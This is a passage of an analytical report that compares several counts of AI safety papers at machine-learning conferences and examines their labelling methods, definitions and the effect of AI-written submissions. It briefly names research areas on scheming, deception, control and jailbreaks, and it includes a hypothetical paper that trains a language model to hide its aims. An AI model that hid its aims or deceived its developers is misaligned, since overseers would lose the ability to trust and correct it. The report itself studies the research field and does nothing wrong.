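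The true uncertainty is even wider than the interval, which doesn't account for wrong labels or for the fact that safety papers are not fully independent, since one research group may submit several. If three of the nine papers were wrongly labeled as safety papers and the 2026 count was correct, the rise would be about 38-fold.

Combining 2020 to 2022 gives a larger base, and so a much steadier estimate of how much the safety share has grown. The three conferences accepted 13,341 papers in those years, and the Tracker labels 105 of them (0.8%) as safety. The 2026 share is about 11 times that, though chance variation gives a range of roughly 9 to 13. This multiple is smaller than the one from the smaller base, but it is the better one to quote.

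### What the Tracker's safety papers study

The counts below cover all years together.

| Subdomain | Subject | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What goes on inside a model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Training models to pursue what people intend | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Resisting inputs designed to fool a model | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a model to find its weaknesses | 286 |
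| Safeguards | Filters and other barriers to misuse | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising work that people cannot easily check | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing whether a model could help cause serious harm | 55 |
| Monitoring | Watching models in use for signs of trouble | 53 |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from AI systems interacting | 45 |
| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead people or hide their aims | 34 |
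| Agent foundations | Theory of goal-directed systems | 27 |
| Policy and governance | Rules and institutions for AI | 26 |
| Control | Limiting the damage a misaligned model could do | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | How AI may develop and how to prepare | 8 |
| Model organisms | Models deliberately given a flaw for study | 5 |
| Biorisk | AI assistance with biological weapons | 3 |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems have interests of their own | 2 |

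The four largest subdomains contain 73% of the papers. All four are obviously useful to a company that sells a chatbot, which needs to understand its product, make it follow instructions and keep users from breaking it. Topics that matter only if a model might work against its developers are rare. The Tracker's makers describe control, model organisms and AI welfare as nearly absent, with 16 papers across the three topics.

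Those small numbers partly result from the labelling. The table gives each paper one subdomain, so a paper on monitoring a model for deception counts in only one of the two rows. Researchers may also publish such work mainly in preprints and at workshops, which the Tracker leaves out.

### Silva and Oduro's count

*Whose Safety?*, which Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro posted in November 2026, covers more conferences than the Tracker and uses a more elaborate procedure. Its 69,290 main-track papers come from the Tracker's three conferences and seven others: AAAI, three conferences on language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) and three on the ethics and social effects of AI (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). Silva and Oduro also collected papers from 2026 but left them out because several conferences had not yet published their proceedings.

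A language model sorted the papers in two stages. First, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes, with instructions to classify uncertain cases as safety or ethics. This produced the 3,172 safety candidates and another 5,202 for ethics. Then a later version of the same model read only the candidates, using a prompt of about 4,100 words with worked examples of difficult cases. It scored each paper 1 if safety or ethics was a side note, 2 if it was a goal equal to others, and 3 if it was the main goal. Removing the papers that scored 1 left 2,182 confirmed safety papers and 4,226 confirmed ethics papers. Using two stages cost about 81% less than using the long prompt on every paper.

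The second stage could remove papers, but it could not add back safety papers that the first stage had classified as reliability or general machine learning, because the model did not recheck those. It also could not move papers between safety and ethics. The model could note that a paper seemed to belong in another class, but the note did not change the paper's class.

Confirmed safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. As in the Tracker, the share rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024, when the number of papers went from 160 to 580. Of all the confirmed safety papers, 97% appeared at the machine-learning and language conferences rather than the three ethics conferences.

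Ethics papers went from 318 to 1,213 over the same period and stayed at between 5% and 7% of the total. In 2025 safety overtook ethics by 69 papers, or 6.4% of the total to 6.0%. A modest change in the classification rules could reverse that lead. Silva and Oduro, for instance, count privacy-preserving learning as ethics, along with most research on social bias in language models. The lead is much more secure at the machine-learning and language conferences, which accepted 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers that year.

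### Checking the labels

Silva and Oduro tested their labels far more thoroughly than the Tracker's makers report doing. They gave samples of the papers to Google's Gemma 4, with the same prompts, and measured how often it agreed with DeepSeek. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper at the first stage 98% of the time, after Silva and Oduro weighted the sample to match the full set. They agreed on whether to confirm a paper at the second stage 85% of the time.

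Raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Two people who each say "yes" to a random 90% of papers will agree on 82% of them without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means that two labellers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. The first-stage decision had a very high kappa of 0.89. The second-stage decision, which determines whether a paper counts as confirmed, had a kappa of only 0.46 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.61), which is usually called "moderate". At this stage the models agreed on about 85% of papers, but they would have agreed on about 72% by chance, so their agreement was 13 percentage points above chance out of a possible 28.

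Silva and Oduro call this their weakest label but argue that kappa makes it look worse than it is. Kappa falls sharply when one answer dominates, and DeepSeek confirmed 77% of the candidates. Gwet's AC1, a measure less sensitive to this imbalance, was 0.79. One of the two also read the 34 sampled papers on which the models had disagreed about confirmation, and agreed with DeepSeek on 29.

The published figures imply that Gemma confirmed about 91% of candidates, since DeepSeek confirmed 77% and chance agreement was 72%. Nearly all the disagreements were therefore papers that Gemma would have kept and DeepSeek removed. If Gemma had done the second stage, the study would have confirmed around 7,600 papers on safety and ethics together, instead of 6,408. The author's verdicts suggest that DeepSeek's stricter standard was better, but the paper does not make clear whether the author could see the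 models' answers while judging.

These checks also cannot catch mistakes that both models made, and only one person did the reading. The kappa of 0.46 covers safety and ethics papers together. Silva and Oduro give no separate figure for the safety candidates, and the sample for this stage included only about 100 of them.

### How the second stage affects the measured growth

Silva and Oduro concluded that their lenient first stage had not created the growth, because the confirmed share stayed about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the first-stage share in every year. This is good evidence that safety's share of accepted papers rose by about six percentage points between 2020 and 2025, whichever series one uses.

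The same steady gap makes the 13-fold rise much less certain. If the gap was 1.5 points in both 2020 and 2025, the first-stage share rose fourfold, from about 2% to about 7.9%. The second stage would have confirmed about a quarter of the safety candidates from 2020 and about four-fifths of those from 2025.

Silva and Oduro take this to mean that safety papers became more focused on safety as the field grew. They may be right, since authors had more reason to present safety as their main goal once it was a recognised subject. But the model might also detect a safety motive more easily in an abstract that uses the vocabulary of 2025. The Gemma comparison can't show which explanation is correct, because a random sample of 100 safety candidates would include only a handful from 2020. To find out, someone would have to read the early candidates that the second stage removed, probably about 100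 papers.

Silva and Oduro also checked their classification against Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap!* (2026), which sorted papers from many of the same conferences into safety and ethics. They could match 4,317 papers by title. Of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled ethics, Silva and Oduro's first stage gave 81% the same label. Of the 1,882 labelled safety, it gave only 27% the same label and put most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning.

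Roytburg and Miller's broad definition of safety, which includes robustness and explainability, accounts for much of the difference. Silva and Oduro conclude that what counts as safety depends on the definition used. The comparison supports that conclusion and their ethics labels, but it barely tests their safety labels, because the two studies defined safety differently.

### Whose harms count as safety

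Silva and Oduro mainly set out to argue that AI safety, now the dominant way of talking about the dangers of AI, leaves out harm to Black people. Measuring growth was a secondary aim. They start from the work of the Jamaican writer and philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who held that modern Western thought treats one conception of the human, which she called Man, as if it were humanity itself, and that this conception depends on the subjugation of Black people. Silva and Oduro say that safety researchers claim to protect everyone but concentrate on the catastrophes that would affect Man. In their account, researchers classify well-documented harms to Black people in health care, hiring and speech recognition as bias, and publish work on them as ethics.

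Counting papers cannot test most of this argument, including its claims about the history of ideas and why researchers choose their subjects. Silva and Oduro drew three narrower predictions from the argument and compared them with the data.

The researchers expected work on racial harm to remain marginal while safety work became mainstream. They found 254 papers with a substantial focus on race, 55% of them at the three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5% of papers on all topics. The yearly number grew from 17 to 69, but only about as fast as ethics research as a whole.

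As expected, safety papers relied more on measurements of models than on evidence from people. About 94% of them used automated metrics, while around 1% studied people and 0.4% audited a system. Among ethics papers, about 10% studied people and 5% audited a system.

Finally, they expected that researchers would not treat harm to Black communities as a safety problem. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, six of them only as a feature of a dataset, and none named Black communities. Only 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and the safety papers' share hardly changed as the field grew.

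Silva and Oduro's rules put most research on social bias in language models in the ethics class, so safety papers were bound to mention race less often. They raise this objection themselves and say they avoid the problem by using three measures that do not depend on a paper's class. But one of the three is how often safety papers mention race, which does depend on which papers count as safety.

The other two are sounder: where the race-focused papers appeared, and the words each abstract uses to describe racial harm, which the model recorded separately from the class. Only 3 of the 254 race-focused papers used safety terms. The rest included several studies of safety measures, such as filters for toxic language that work badly for speakers of African American English. These studies could easily have presented the problems as failures of safety, but presented them as matters of ethics instead.

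The counts show that researchers keep the two subjects apart, but they are weaker evidence that safety is unusual in this respect. Interpretability is the largest safety subdomain, and only 2% of its papers mention harm to people, probably because most of them are about the internal workings of models. Silva and Oduro did not code race or social harm in papers on reliability or general machine learning, so we can't tell whether safety researchers neglect these subjects more than other technical researchers do.

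Silva and Oduro also object that public arguments for AI safety often appeal to catastrophe, but only 28 of the 2,182 papers (1.3%) are about control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biorisk.

### How far the two counts confirm each other

The yearly shares from the two projects are very close:

| Year | Three conferences (Tracker) | Ten conferences (*Whose Safety?*) |
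|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 26 papers, 0.7% | 34 papers, 0.5% |
| 2023 | 101 papers, 1.5% | 160 papers, 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 papers, 4.2% | 580 papers, 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 papers, 6.1% | 1,282 papers, 6.4% |

For 2020 to 2025 as a whole, the safety share is 3.2% in the Tracker and 3.1% in Silva and Oduro's study. This agreement is only weak confirmation because the two counts have so much in common. Both use models from DeepSeek's V4 series, which probably share much of their training and so tend to make the same mistakes. Both use only titles and abstracts. Well over half of the papers in Silva and Oduro's study, the larger of the two, come from the Tracker's three conferences.

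The categories are also almost the same. Both projects have a class for frontier safety and misalignment and another for truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI, and all 17 of the Tracker's subdomains appear among Silva and Oduro's 19. Silva and Oduro say they adapted their subdomains from published research agendas, and their reference list does not include the Tracker. Whatever the reason for the overlap, agreement between two such similar procedures is mainly evidence that the results are repeatable, and much weaker evidence that they are correct.

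The match also depends on which of Silva and Oduro's figures one uses. Their first stage, which was the step most like the Tracker's single pass, put 4.6% of papers under safety, nearly 50% more than they eventually confirmed. A model from the same series, choosing between nearly the same classes, can therefore give quite a different total if it is instructed to keep doubtful cases. The agreement between Gemma and DeepSeek on the first stage is better independent evidence, because the models come from different companies. Gemma would have kept 12.5% of all papers for safety or ethics, and DeepSeek kept 12.1%.

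The two projects agree less well about what the safety papers study:

| Subdomain | Tracker, 2019–2026 | *Whose Safety?*, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 28.2% | 34.9% |
| Alignment training | 19.6% | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 12.8% | 5.8% |
| Red-teaming | 12.3% | 19.3% |
| Scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biorisk | 4.3% | 1.3% |

Some of these differences are harmless. Adversarial robustness and red-teaming together make up 25% of the safety papers in both counts, so the models evidently identified similar amounts of research on attacks and defences but divided it differently between the two categories. Results that depend on the total don't change, but a trend in red-teaming alone would be unreliable.

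The difference in the last row is harder to explain. The Tracker has 101 papers on those four topics and Silva and Oduro have 28, though their totals for safety are similar. One possible reason is that the Tracker includes 2026, which supplies 43% of its safety papers. But if only 1.3% of its earlier safety papers were on these topics, as in the other study, then about 84 of the 999 from 2026, or 8.4%, would have to be, which would be a remarkable change in a single year. Another possible reason is that Silva and Oduro have two subdomains that the Tracker lacks, one for evaluations of harm and trustworthiness and one for auditing. The Tracker might have filed some of the 104 papers in these subdomains under dangerous capabilities. Silva and Oduro's 1.3% is therefore weak evidence that the field ignores catastrophic risk, although even the Tracker's figure is low.

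The counts differ most for the early years. In the Tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Silva and Oduro put 56% of the safety papers from 2020 under interpretability and monitoring, and at most 18%, about six papers, could have been on adversarial robustness. The Tracker therefore suggests a shift towards interpretability, whereas Silva and Oduro describe a shift from understanding models towards attacking and constraining them.

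Some disagreement is unsurprising, since there are so few papers a year and one count covers seven more conferences than the other. Even the similar totals for 2020 could come from two rather different sets of papers. Matching the two projects' labels paper by paper would show how much the sets overlap. The Tracker's labels are already public, and Silva and Oduro plan to release theirs once a conference or journal accepts their paper.

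## Workshops, submission categories and work outside the main programme

The Tracker and the study by Silva and Oduro cover only main-track papers. Safety researchers also present work at workshops, and companies and independent researchers publish much of theirs outside conferences. Other sources of figures include Stanford's keyword count of papers on "responsible AI" and the subject areas that authors choose when they submit a paper.

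### Safety workshops since 2016

Researchers held safety workshops at these conferences at least three years before the Tracker's series begins in 2019. Some of the better-known ones are:

| Year | Conference | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | ICML, NeurIPS | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild |
| 2017 | ICML | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild |
| 2017 | NeurIPS | Aligned Artificial Intelligence |
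| 2019 | ICLR | Safe Machine Learning |
| 2022 | NeurIPS | ML Safety |
| 2023, 2024 | NeurIPS | Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research |
| 2024 | ICML | Mechanistic Interpretability |
| 2025 | ICML | Technical AI Governance |
| 2025 | NeurIPS | Mechanistic Interpretability |
| 2026 | ICML | Mechanistic Interpretability |

The early workshops dealt with the reliability of machine learning in general or with how to align AI systems. Most of those since 2023 have been about language models or interpretability. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, has grown especially fast. Submissions to its workshop rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the third edition, reports that the second drew more than 600 people.

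Any list of safety workshops depends on judgement about what to include. Nguyen, Malladi and colleagues ran *Attributing Model Behavior at Scale (ATTRIB)* at NeurIPS 2024, on how training data and other design choices combine to produce a model's behaviour. That work is useful to safety researchers and to anyone else who wants a better model. ICLR's 2026 programme had a workshop on agents that keep learning for as long as they are in use, whose several aims included long-term alignment, and another on AI that improves itself. Counting all of these would give a higher total than counting only workshops with "safety" in the title.

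### How a workshop gets a place

A workshop takes place only if researchers propose it and the conference has room for it. ICLR took workshop proposals for its 2026 meeting from 8 September to 10 October 2025 and scheduled its decisions for 1 December. It suggested that organisers set a paper deadline of 30 January and required them to notify authors by 1 March. Authors could therefore learn the result in about a month, compared with twenty weeks for the NeurIPS main track.

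Reviewers checked whether each proposal had plans for handling conflicts of interest, presenting contributed papers and regulating the use of language models. ICLR (2026) received a record 135 valid proposals and accepted 40, a number that depended on how many rooms the venue in Rio de Janeiro had. Space is also a constraint at NeurIPS, where Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues (2026) write in *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* that competition has grown "alongside logistical constraints". NeurIPS (2026) said it would have liked to accept many more proposals for its meetings in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta.

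The number of safety workshops is therefore a poor measure of interest in safety. Suppose five groups propose safety workshops one year and fifteen the next. If the chairs want a varied programme and have the same number of rooms, they might accept three each year. A workshop can also disappear because its organisers are busy and nobody else applies. ICLR counted 2026 as its eighth year with workshops, so if it has held them every year, they began in 2019. The lack of an earlier safety workshop there is not evidence of what its participants cared about.

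The number of papers submitted to a workshop is a better guide than the number accepted, because room size can limit acceptances but does not have to limit submissions. The 2026 mechanistic interpretability workshop had space for roughly 200 posters, and its chairs accepted further papers as virtual posters to avoid rejecting good work for lack of space. Without that decision, the number of accepted papers could have stayed the same however many people submitted.

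### The subject areas authors choose

Authors also choose a subject area when they submit a paper to the main track. These areas do not match either definition of safety, although counting them would draw on authors' knowledge of their own work and would not require building a classifier.

ICLR's 2026 submission form had a single area for "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations". The nearest entry in ICLR's list of topics for authors was "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy", with no mention of alignment. That list had a separate topic for the interpretation of learned representations. Interpretability is the largest safety subdomain in both main-track counts, so a count of the combined area would probably miss many safety papers.

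A count based on the combined area would also include many papers on other subjects. One paper in that area is about attacking image-compression software, and another is about training a shared model without pooling private data. Neither is safety research under the frontier definition. Authors can also submit alignment papers under a different area. One 2026 conference paper, on aligning language models with conflicting preferences, has "AI Safety" among its keywords but large language models as its subject area.

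PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) counts posters by the blog's own topics, not by the areas authors chose. It puts 953 posters, or 17.6%, under safety, alignment and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). That is more than twice the Tracker's 8.3% for ICLR and ICML combined in 2026. The blog's topics overlap, and its figures imply that the average poster belongs to at least 2.3 of them. The topics are also very broad, with 2,260 posters under language and foundation models, whereas Kommersant reported 851 ICLR papers directly about large language models. The 17.6% is better read as the share of papers that touch on safety than as the share mainly about it.

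Changes to the list of areas can make a field appear to grow when it hasn't. Suppose a conference accepts 4,000 papers a year, and 200 of them (5%) are in an area called "fairness, safety and privacy". The organisers add "alignment" to the name, and 80 papers that would have been listed under reinforcement learning are now listed in this area instead. Its share rises to 7%, although everyone is doing the same research as before. To compare the years before and after the change, someone would have to sort at least one year's papers under both lists.

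Adding a submission track can make an existing subject look new. According to Wiegreffe (2024), deep-learning researchers began to do more work on interpretability between 2015 and 2017, and the first BlackboxNLP workshop, on interpreting language-processing models, took place in November 2018. The main computational-linguistics conferences had no track for the subject until July 2020, so a count of papers in that track would miss the earlier work and show the subject appearing suddenly in 2020.

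### Responsible AI in the Stanford AI Index

The *AI Index Report 2026* counts papers on "responsible AI" at six conferences: the three the Tracker covers, AAAI, and the ethics conferences AIES and FAccT. The report is the latest edition of an annual collection of AI statistics from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. Stanford HAI used keywords to find papers on privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety. This is close to the broad definition of safety, with privacy added.

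| Year | Responsible-AI papers |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 329 |
| 2020 | 489 |
| 2021 | 644 |
| 2022 | 696 |
| 2023 | 992 |
| 2024 | 1,278 |
| 2025 | 1,521 |

The count grew 4.6-fold, but the conferences grew too. Responsible AI made up about 8% of papers at each of the four general conferences in 2025. Stanford HAI describes this share as flat since 2019, apart from a fall at AAAI from around 13% in 2024. The totals for 2023 and 2024 match those in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), so Stanford HAI has not revised them.

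Security and safety was the largest subtopic in 2025, with 641 papers, up from 276 in 2023 and 521 in 2024. It grew fastest in 2024, as did the Tracker's safety share. It added the most papers of any subtopic between 2024 and 2025, and Stanford HAI calls it the fastest-growing, but privacy grew at a higher rate that year (33% compared with 23%). The four subtopic counts add up to 1,756, a total that can include the same paper more than once.

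The figures for the ethics conferences suggest that the keywords miss many relevant papers. Only 67% of papers at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, counted as responsible AI, and only 55% at AIES, which is about AI, ethics and society. Most readers would probably put nearly all the papers at both conferences in that category. Some of the uncounted papers may cover topics outside Stanford HAI's four, such as the environmental impact of AI, but these are unlikely to make up a third of one conference and almost half of the other. The keywords may miss an even larger share at the general conferences, where authors have less reason to use the vocabulary of responsible AI. The Tracker found 744 safety papers at three conferences in 2025, more than Stanford HAI found on security and safety at six.

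The national figures also may not be comparable from year to year. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of responsible-AI papers fell from 788 to 394 for the United States and rose from 322 to 812 for China. Stanford HAI points out that China leads in AI publications generally, but that lead did not appear in a single year. American researchers are unlikely to have halved their output while the total grew by 19%. It seems more plausible that the institute changed how it assigned papers to countries, though it does not report doing so.

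### What companies publish elsewhere

Companies put much of their research on their own websites. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research on generative AI by five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. They started with OpenAlex, one of the five sources behind ETO's corpus, but found that it contained no papers from Anthropic, so they collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' websites instead. A safety share calculated from OpenAlex alone may therefore omit Anthropic, one of the companies best known for safety research.

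Strauss and colleagues used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. Safety's share of the research is uncertain because their totals for generative AI papers conflict. They list 2,157 company papers and 6,104 university papers, or 8,261 together, but elsewhere give a total of 9,439. The difference is exactly 1,178, so either the lists leave out the safety papers or the larger total counts them twice. Safety made up 15% of company papers and 12% of university papers if the lists leave them out, or 18% and 13% if the larger total counts them twice.

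Company safety research increasingly concentrates on aligning models and testing them before release, while work on ethics and bias now comes almost entirely from universities. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with problems such as persuasion, misinformation, or the use of AI in medicine and finance. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' choices partly to commercial incentives, since research on the harms of a product already on sale could hurt sales or invite lawsuits. Their data are consistent with this, but also with the simpler explanation that people who build models tend to study models. The low university figure suggests that commercial pressure is only part of the explanation.

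Even a deliberate search can miss many of a company's papers. Strauss and colleagues drew partly on a dataset that Delaney and colleagues had built by searching arXiv titles for keywords and following links on company websites. A reader familiar with the literature on mechanistic interpretability estimated that this earlier dataset missed about half of Google DeepMind's output on the subject. Delaney and colleagues acknowledged this limitation of their method. They also counted Anthropic's informal research updates as papers because Anthropic called them papers on its website, although other companies might not do the same for similar work.

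This difference in units makes comparing companies risky. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to judge from titles alone whether publications were about safety. The sample contained 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Safety's share fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. The post concludes that Anthropic's reputation for safety mostly reflects its output around 2023, but it also suggests that the share may have fallen only because the company's product teams have started to publish more. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, about six a year, so a couple of posts could considerably change its share in any one year. I would not draw conclusions about OpenAI's or Anthropic's priorities from these trends.

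Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model and the safety tests they ran on it. The main-track counts leave them out too. Research on dangerous capabilities is probably undercounted most, because companies can test a model before outsiders have access to it and may report the results only in its system card.

### Work that stays on forums

*You should go to ML conferences*, a forum post addressed to safety researchers, estimates that mainstream machine learning takes one to five years to rediscover conceptual ideas already discussed on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Conference authors almost never cite the earlier posts, sometimes because it is convenient to present an idea as new but often, the post suggests, because they have not heard of them. If this is right, main-track counts will date the start of some topics several years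 too late, and part of the growth in those topics will come from researchers rediscovering older ideas.

The post's guess is that conferences have two to three times as much relevant work as the forums for safety research on systems like those in use today. These are one person's impressions, in a post urging readers to attend conferences, which is a reason to emphasise how much they are missing. Still, the impressions fit the Tracker's very low counts for control, strategy and model organisms. For subjects that developed on forums, low main-track counts are weak evidence that few people work on them.

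Adding forum posts to a count would create other problems, as Kirchner and colleagues' dataset illustrated. A post can contain months of research or an afternoon's thoughts, and no reviewers set a minimum. Until recently, the effort of writing a conference paper set a rough minimum for papers, but language models have greatly reduced that effort.

### Submissions written by language models

The chairs of the 2026 mechanistic interpretability workshop read hundreds of abstracts and, though they were specialists, often could not tell what one claimed after reading it three times. They suspected that language models had written many of the abstracts, so they ran every submission and review from all three editions of the workshop through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-generated text. Pangram's maker provided the service free. The program splits a paper into chunks, and the chairs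 recorded the percentage of chunks it flagged.

AI-generated text had become more common, and the share of submissions with a single author had also risen, from 9% in 2024 to 24% in 2026. Over the same period, the share from people who were first author on more than one submission rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six. Both kinds of paper contained more AI-generated text than average. Single-author papers account for a little over a quarter of the workshop's growth, and without them submissions would still have risen about 4.7-fold. Much of that rise could be real growth in the field.

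NeurIPS (2026) found a similar rise in its position-paper track, which required people to write the papers substantially themselves. Pangram flagged every part of 28.2% of submissions, compared with 8.2% in 2025. But the result depends heavily on how much text the program judges at a time:

| Length of each passage | At least 90% of passages flagged | All passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 250–350 words | 42.7% of papers | 28.2% of papers |
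| About 100 words | 12.7% of papers | 2.2% of papers |

Pangram can flag a whole long passage when a model wrote only part of it, and it misses more when passages are short. In a test on ten papers written by ChatGPT, it flagged every long passage but missed at least one short passage in each paper. The increase from 2025 is more trustworthy than the level in either year, because both figures come from the same settings. The track's chairs used the shorter passages to decide which submissions to act on. They rejected 178 without review and asked for evidence of how another 123 were written.

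Pangram used its own detection software to class 61% of submissions to ICLR 2026 as mostly human-written and several hundred as entirely AI-generated. The company sells this software, so it benefits from public concern about AI-generated papers. Hallucinated references, which are citations to work that does not exist, provide evidence that doesn't depend on a detector. ICLR (2026) rejected all papers in which they were confirmed, and said this partly explained why it had rejected more papers than usual without review.

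### What cheap papers do to the counts

Pangram detects a style of writing, which is only loosely related to effort. A researcher may spend a year on experiments and then ask a language model to improve the English, or may write every sentence of a paper about experiments that an AI agent ran overnight. The significance of a count depends on how much work an average paper represents. If a workshop's submissions rise from 300 to 750 while the average work behind each falls from 400 hours to 200, submissions rise by 150% but the total time people spend on research rises by only 25%.

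Screening and peer review remove some of the papers that took the least effort to write. At the mechanistic interpretability workshop, the chairs rejected 59 of the 801 submissions before review, for incomprehensible abstracts or serious fabrication of references. Reviewers then accepted papers with a lot of AI-generated text much less often than others. Over 90% of the spotlights, the workshop's highest category, had less than a quarter of their text flagged as AI-generated. Low-effort papers should therefore distort counts of accepted papers less than counts of submissions.

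But reviewers also use language models. In 2026, Pangram flagged 17% of the workshop's reviews as entirely AI-generated. For 24 heavily AI-generated papers, the chairs compared a review that Pangram classed as AI-generated with one it classed as human-written. The AI-generated reviews scored them 1.38 points higher on average. The sample is small and comes from one workshop, but if it is typical, review will become a weaker filter as more reviewers rely on models.

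A weak paper can also pass ordinary review at a lenient workshop. In 2025 the makers of the AI Scientist, a system that writes research papers, submitted three of its papers to an ICLR workshop with the organisers' permission, and reviewers accepted one. According to AI Productivity, the process took about 15 hours and cost roughly $140. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with about 32% at the main conference, and all three papers fell well short of the main conference's standard.

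Dividing safety papers by all papers would correct for papers becoming easier to write only if output rose equally in every subject, and it may not, because some research is easier to automate. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls the subject "a dream problem for research agents" because the experiments run entirely on computers and researchers can test the findings directly. He argues that the bottleneck has moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the results. Interpretability makes up so much of safety research that automating it could raise safety's share of papers even if researchers divided their time between subjects as before.

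New submission limits will also affect the counts. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, where single-author papers rose 13-fold in a year, plans to give each author an annual submission allowance, and co-authored papers will use less of it. Someone who only writes alone could submit two papers a year, or four if they also review for the journal. ICLR 2027 limits everyone to 20 submissions and "new authors", a category based on where people have published before, to one. An established researcher from another discipline who takes up AI safety could count as a new author, so the 2027 count may understate how much newcomers are doing.

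## Why the counts disagree

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) counted safety papers as a whole in *Brainrot*, but their main aim was to show that researchers neglect chatbot addiction and the loss of skills through reliance on AI. They searched titles and abstracts at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) for keywords about the harms of generative AI, which produces text and images. They found only 10 papers on such harms among about 18,000 from 2025. Roytburg and Miller, whose labels Silva and Oduro compared with their own, selected safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences to study how much researchers in the two fields work together.

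### The estimates side by side

| Count | Years | Papers covered | Definition | Method | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 2018–2023 | AI research in English | Broad | Trained classifier | About 2% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 2020–2025 | 12 conferences and some workshops | Broad, with ethics separate | Keywords, then a language model | 2.8% |
| Silva and Oduro | 2020–2025 | 10 conferences | Frontier | Language model, two stages | 3.1% overall; 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
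| AI Safety Research Tracker | 2019–2026 | 3 conferences | Frontier | Language model | 4.2% overall; 0.3% in 2019, 6.1% in 2025, 8.3% in 2026 |
| Stanford HAI | 2025 | 4 general conferences | Broad, plus privacy | Keywords | About 8% at each |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | 2022, 2025 | 3 conferences and ACL's | Harms of generative AI, including hate speech and factual errors | Keywords | About 9%, then 12% |
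| PIRA Blog | 2026 | ICLR | Overlapping topics | Topic labels | 17.6% |

Roytburg and Miller's figure covers only papers whose matching keywords were all about safety. Adding the 609 papers that matched both safety and ethics keywords would raise it to 3.4%.

### Years and denominators

The highest share in the table is nearly sixty times the lowest, but much of that range comes from comparing different years. The Tracker alone gives 0.3% for 2019, 8.3% for 2026 and 4.2% for all eight years together. Four of the counts give a figure for 2025, and the highest is only twice the lowest.

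The share of safety papers also depends on which papers are included in the total. Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition of safety than Silva and Oduro but still got a lower share for the same six years. One reason is that they collected their data in October 2025, before the 2025 NeurIPS and ICML proceedings had reached their databases. Those two meetings make up 12% of Silva and Oduro's papers. If their share of safety papers matched the 2025 average, they would account for about a quarter of Silva and Oduro's safety papers. Without them, Silva and Oduro's share would fall from 3.1% to about 2.7%, slightly below Roytburg and Miller's.

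Another reason is that 51% of Roytburg and Miller's papers come from ACL's archive of language-processing research, which includes workshop papers, demonstrations and tutorials. After filtering, safety and ethics papers together made up 4.1% of that archive, compared with 6.7% of NeurIPS papers.

ETO's denominator is larger still, at around 2 million articles. It includes applied work, such as using a neural network to read X-rays, which is seldom about safety. That is probably why safety papers make up only about 2% of the total under ETO's broad definition, compared with 8% or more under broad definitions at the main conferences.

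### Four papers under different definitions

Once the years and conferences are roughly the same, definitions explain most of what remains. Consider four invented papers:

- The image paper presents a way to stop small changes to a photograph from fooling a classifier.
- The preference paper trains a chatbot on people's choices between pairs of answers.
- The fairness paper audits a hiring system for differences between men and women.
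- The deception paper trains a language model to hide its aims, then tests whether researchers can detect this.

Applying each project's published rules gives roughly these results:

| Paper | ETO | Roytburg and Miller | Tracker; Silva and Oduro | Chalkidis and Søgaard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Safety | Safety | Reliability | Probably not counted |
| Preference | Probably safety | Safety | Safety | Counted if it mentions a listed harm |
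| Fairness | Safety | Ethics | Ethics | Safety |
| Deception | Safety | Safety | Safety | Probably not counted |

ETO's rules could include all four papers, while the two frontier counts would include only the preference and deception papers. Chalkidis and Søgaard report the highest share for 2025 of these four counts, but they looked for discrimination and hate speech, harmful content, malicious use and false information. None of these topics covers a model that works against its developers, so they may have missed the deception paper, which most safety researchers would consider central to the field.

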